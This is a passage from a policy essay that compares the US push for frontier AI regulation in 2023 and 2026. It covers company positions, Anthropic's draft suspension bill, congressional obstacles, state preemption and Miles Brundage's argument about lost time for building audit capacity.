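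The statement is evidence that a leading developer no longer considers voluntary commitments enough, but Lehane endorsed four California bills by name and no federal bill. OpenAI had asked for relief from state AI laws in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, was a main donor to Leading the Future. As in 2023, a company found it easy to support regulation in general, so its position on a particular federal bill would be a better test of its support.

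Anthropic went further and gave lawmakers its own draft. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. No other agency could suspend it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic had a practical reason to want a judge involved, because in June the Trump administration had made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

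### How 2026 differed from 2023

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | No public bill regulating frontier models | Several bills, plus a draft from Anthropic |
| Sponsors | A framework from Hawley and Blumenthal | The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors from both parties; the Senate majority leader was negotiating another bill |
| Organised money | Few safety lobbyists and almost no election spending | Public First raised $80 million, and Leading the Future raised $125 million |
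| Allies | Civil-rights and safety groups mostly campaigned separately | Safety, consumer and family groups signed a joint letter |
| Public priority | Most adults worried little about AI in daily life | 64% thought AI was developing too fast, but few called it their top issue |
| Company positions | Leaders asked for regulation and made voluntary commitments | OpenAI and Anthropic asked for mandatory federal rules |
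| White House stance | Biden required reports by executive order | Trump preferred voluntary measures |
| Federal frontier law | None | None by 4 December |

The joint letter came from a much broader coalition than the one the movement had in 2023. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) published it in September 2026, addressed to Senate leaders. The signatories included the Center for AI Safety's political arm, the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies. They wanted binding federal standards with compulsory independent audits, and they wanted states to keep the power to go further. The Senate talks stalled within two weeks, partly because agreeing on such a law is harder than signing a letter that supports one.

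Trump was the movement's clearest disadvantage. He called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and rejected the companies' calls to slow down. His officials also opposed Republican bills. In February they told Utah's Senate majority leader that a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the state Senate.

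### Structural obstacles

In 2026, the bills had sponsors, the public was worried, and two of the companies most affected wanted rules. If a lack of preparation had been the only problem in 2023, Congress should have found it much easier to act. Congress still had not passed a law, which suggests that it was itself a large part of the problem.

A less controversial AI bill had similar trouble. On 16 September the House voted 417 to 3 for a measure asking state regulators to consider making large data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need. The Senate voted 57 to 43 to advance it, short of the 60 votes it needed (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026)). But Congress then passed rules on data centres' electricity costs as part of the broader permitting law that Trump signed on 3 December. That supports the view that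 a small frontier AI measure would have had its best chance in a larger package.

Committees were another obstacle. In late 2026 some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from them. This problem existed in 2023 too, and neither a better draft nor more money for candidates would have removed it.

Leaders' choices can also look like structural obstacles. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue that Schumer's private forums helped prevent legislation because the press and public learned little about the proposals or why they were needed. They and the youth group Encode Justice had objected to the plan for private forums in June 2023. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving negotiations. Open hearings might have helped, but I doubt they would have changed the result,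 since Congress held televised hearings on children's online safety and still didn't pass the main bill.

### The value of preparation

The progress of the bills, however, suggests that having a detailed text ready saves time. The Romney group took eight months to turn its 2024 framework into a bill. Obernolte and Trahan already had a detailed text in June 2026, so they could respond to criticism and introduce a narrower bill seven weeks later. If advocates had written and debated such a text before 2023, senators could have started from it that summer.

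State laws helped with this preparation because by 2026 several states had passed rules that federal drafters could copy or strengthen. Purser told the Associated Press, in a report carried by WPXI, that these laws were putting pressure on Congress to act. But they also created the preemption dispute. Every serious federal bill in 2026 had to address whether to displace state frontier laws, which did not exist in 2023.

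Industry groups want a single national standard. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. That figure depends on the group's own assumptions (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). Many safety advocates and Democrats want to keep stricter state laws, so a bill that satisfies one side can lose the other's support. This is some evidence that the movement squandered its 2023 opening, because waiting made at least one part of the problem harder.

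### Why the comparison can't settle the charge

Congress's failure to pass a frontier AI law in one year is also weak evidence that structural obstacles mattered more than preparation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Congress had a 5% chance of passing one by December 2026 if structural obstacles mattered most, and a 30% chance if preparation did. The chance of no law would be 95% on the first view and 70% on the second. Someone who started out thinking the two views equally likely should, after seeing no law, give the structural view a 58% chance (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70)).

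Too much else also changed between 2023 and 2026. By 2026, lawmakers could point to recent breaches, which made the danger easier to explain. The companies had become far richer, and some investors were spending heavily to defeat supporters of regulation. Biden would very likely have signed a bipartisan testing bill, but supporters in 2026 had to expect that Trump might veto one. A prepared movement in 2023 would have had a friendlier president and a less organised opposition, but weaker evidence and a less worried public, and nobody knows how those differences would have balanced out.

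The next Congress won't be a clean test either. Democrats' midterm gains leave them four votes short of 60 in the Senate, compared with nine in 2023. But overriding a Trump veto would take at least 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans. A law passed in 2027 would show that 2023 wasn't the only chance, but it wouldn't show that anyone could have passed one in 2023.

### Brundage on the lost time

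Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, also thinks that people who wanted AI regulation lost precious time, but mainly in 2025. In late 2024 he wrote that the United States needed comprehensive AI regulation by the end of the next year. In early 2026, in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, he concluded that the country was far behind and could at best hope to prevent 80% of the risk with 20% of the effort that an earlier start would have allowed.

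Brundage's example of auditing shows how delay can do damage that a later law doesn't fully repair. If governments had begun requiring audits sooner, auditors could have spent 2025 training staff and building their organisations. Instead there weren't enough qualified people to check hundreds of AI companies thoroughly, so he wanted to concentrate on a few dozen at most, and on a narrow set of risks. Even an excellent audit law would take time to work, because auditors would need to gain experience. Brundage has an interest in this example, since AVERI works on audits and he asks readers to consider donating to it, but his point about training time is sound.

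Brundage also criticised people in AI companies and government who said that "Congress is broken" or that nothing happens in an election year. He agreed that Congress was broken, but thought these beliefs were self-fulfilling because they discouraged people from trying. He wanted a federal compromise before the 2026 elections. Several members of Congress tried to reach one, but they had not succeeded by election day. That counts somewhat against his optimism, though Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act only 15 weeks before the elections.

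His argument supports the fifth premise of the charge, that losing time mattered, more than it supports the focus on 2023. If the country could still have passed a good law in 2025, the movement hadn't lost its only opportunity in 2023. But a federal law in 2023 or 2024 would have given companies, auditors and regulators at least a year of practice before the breaches of summer 2026.
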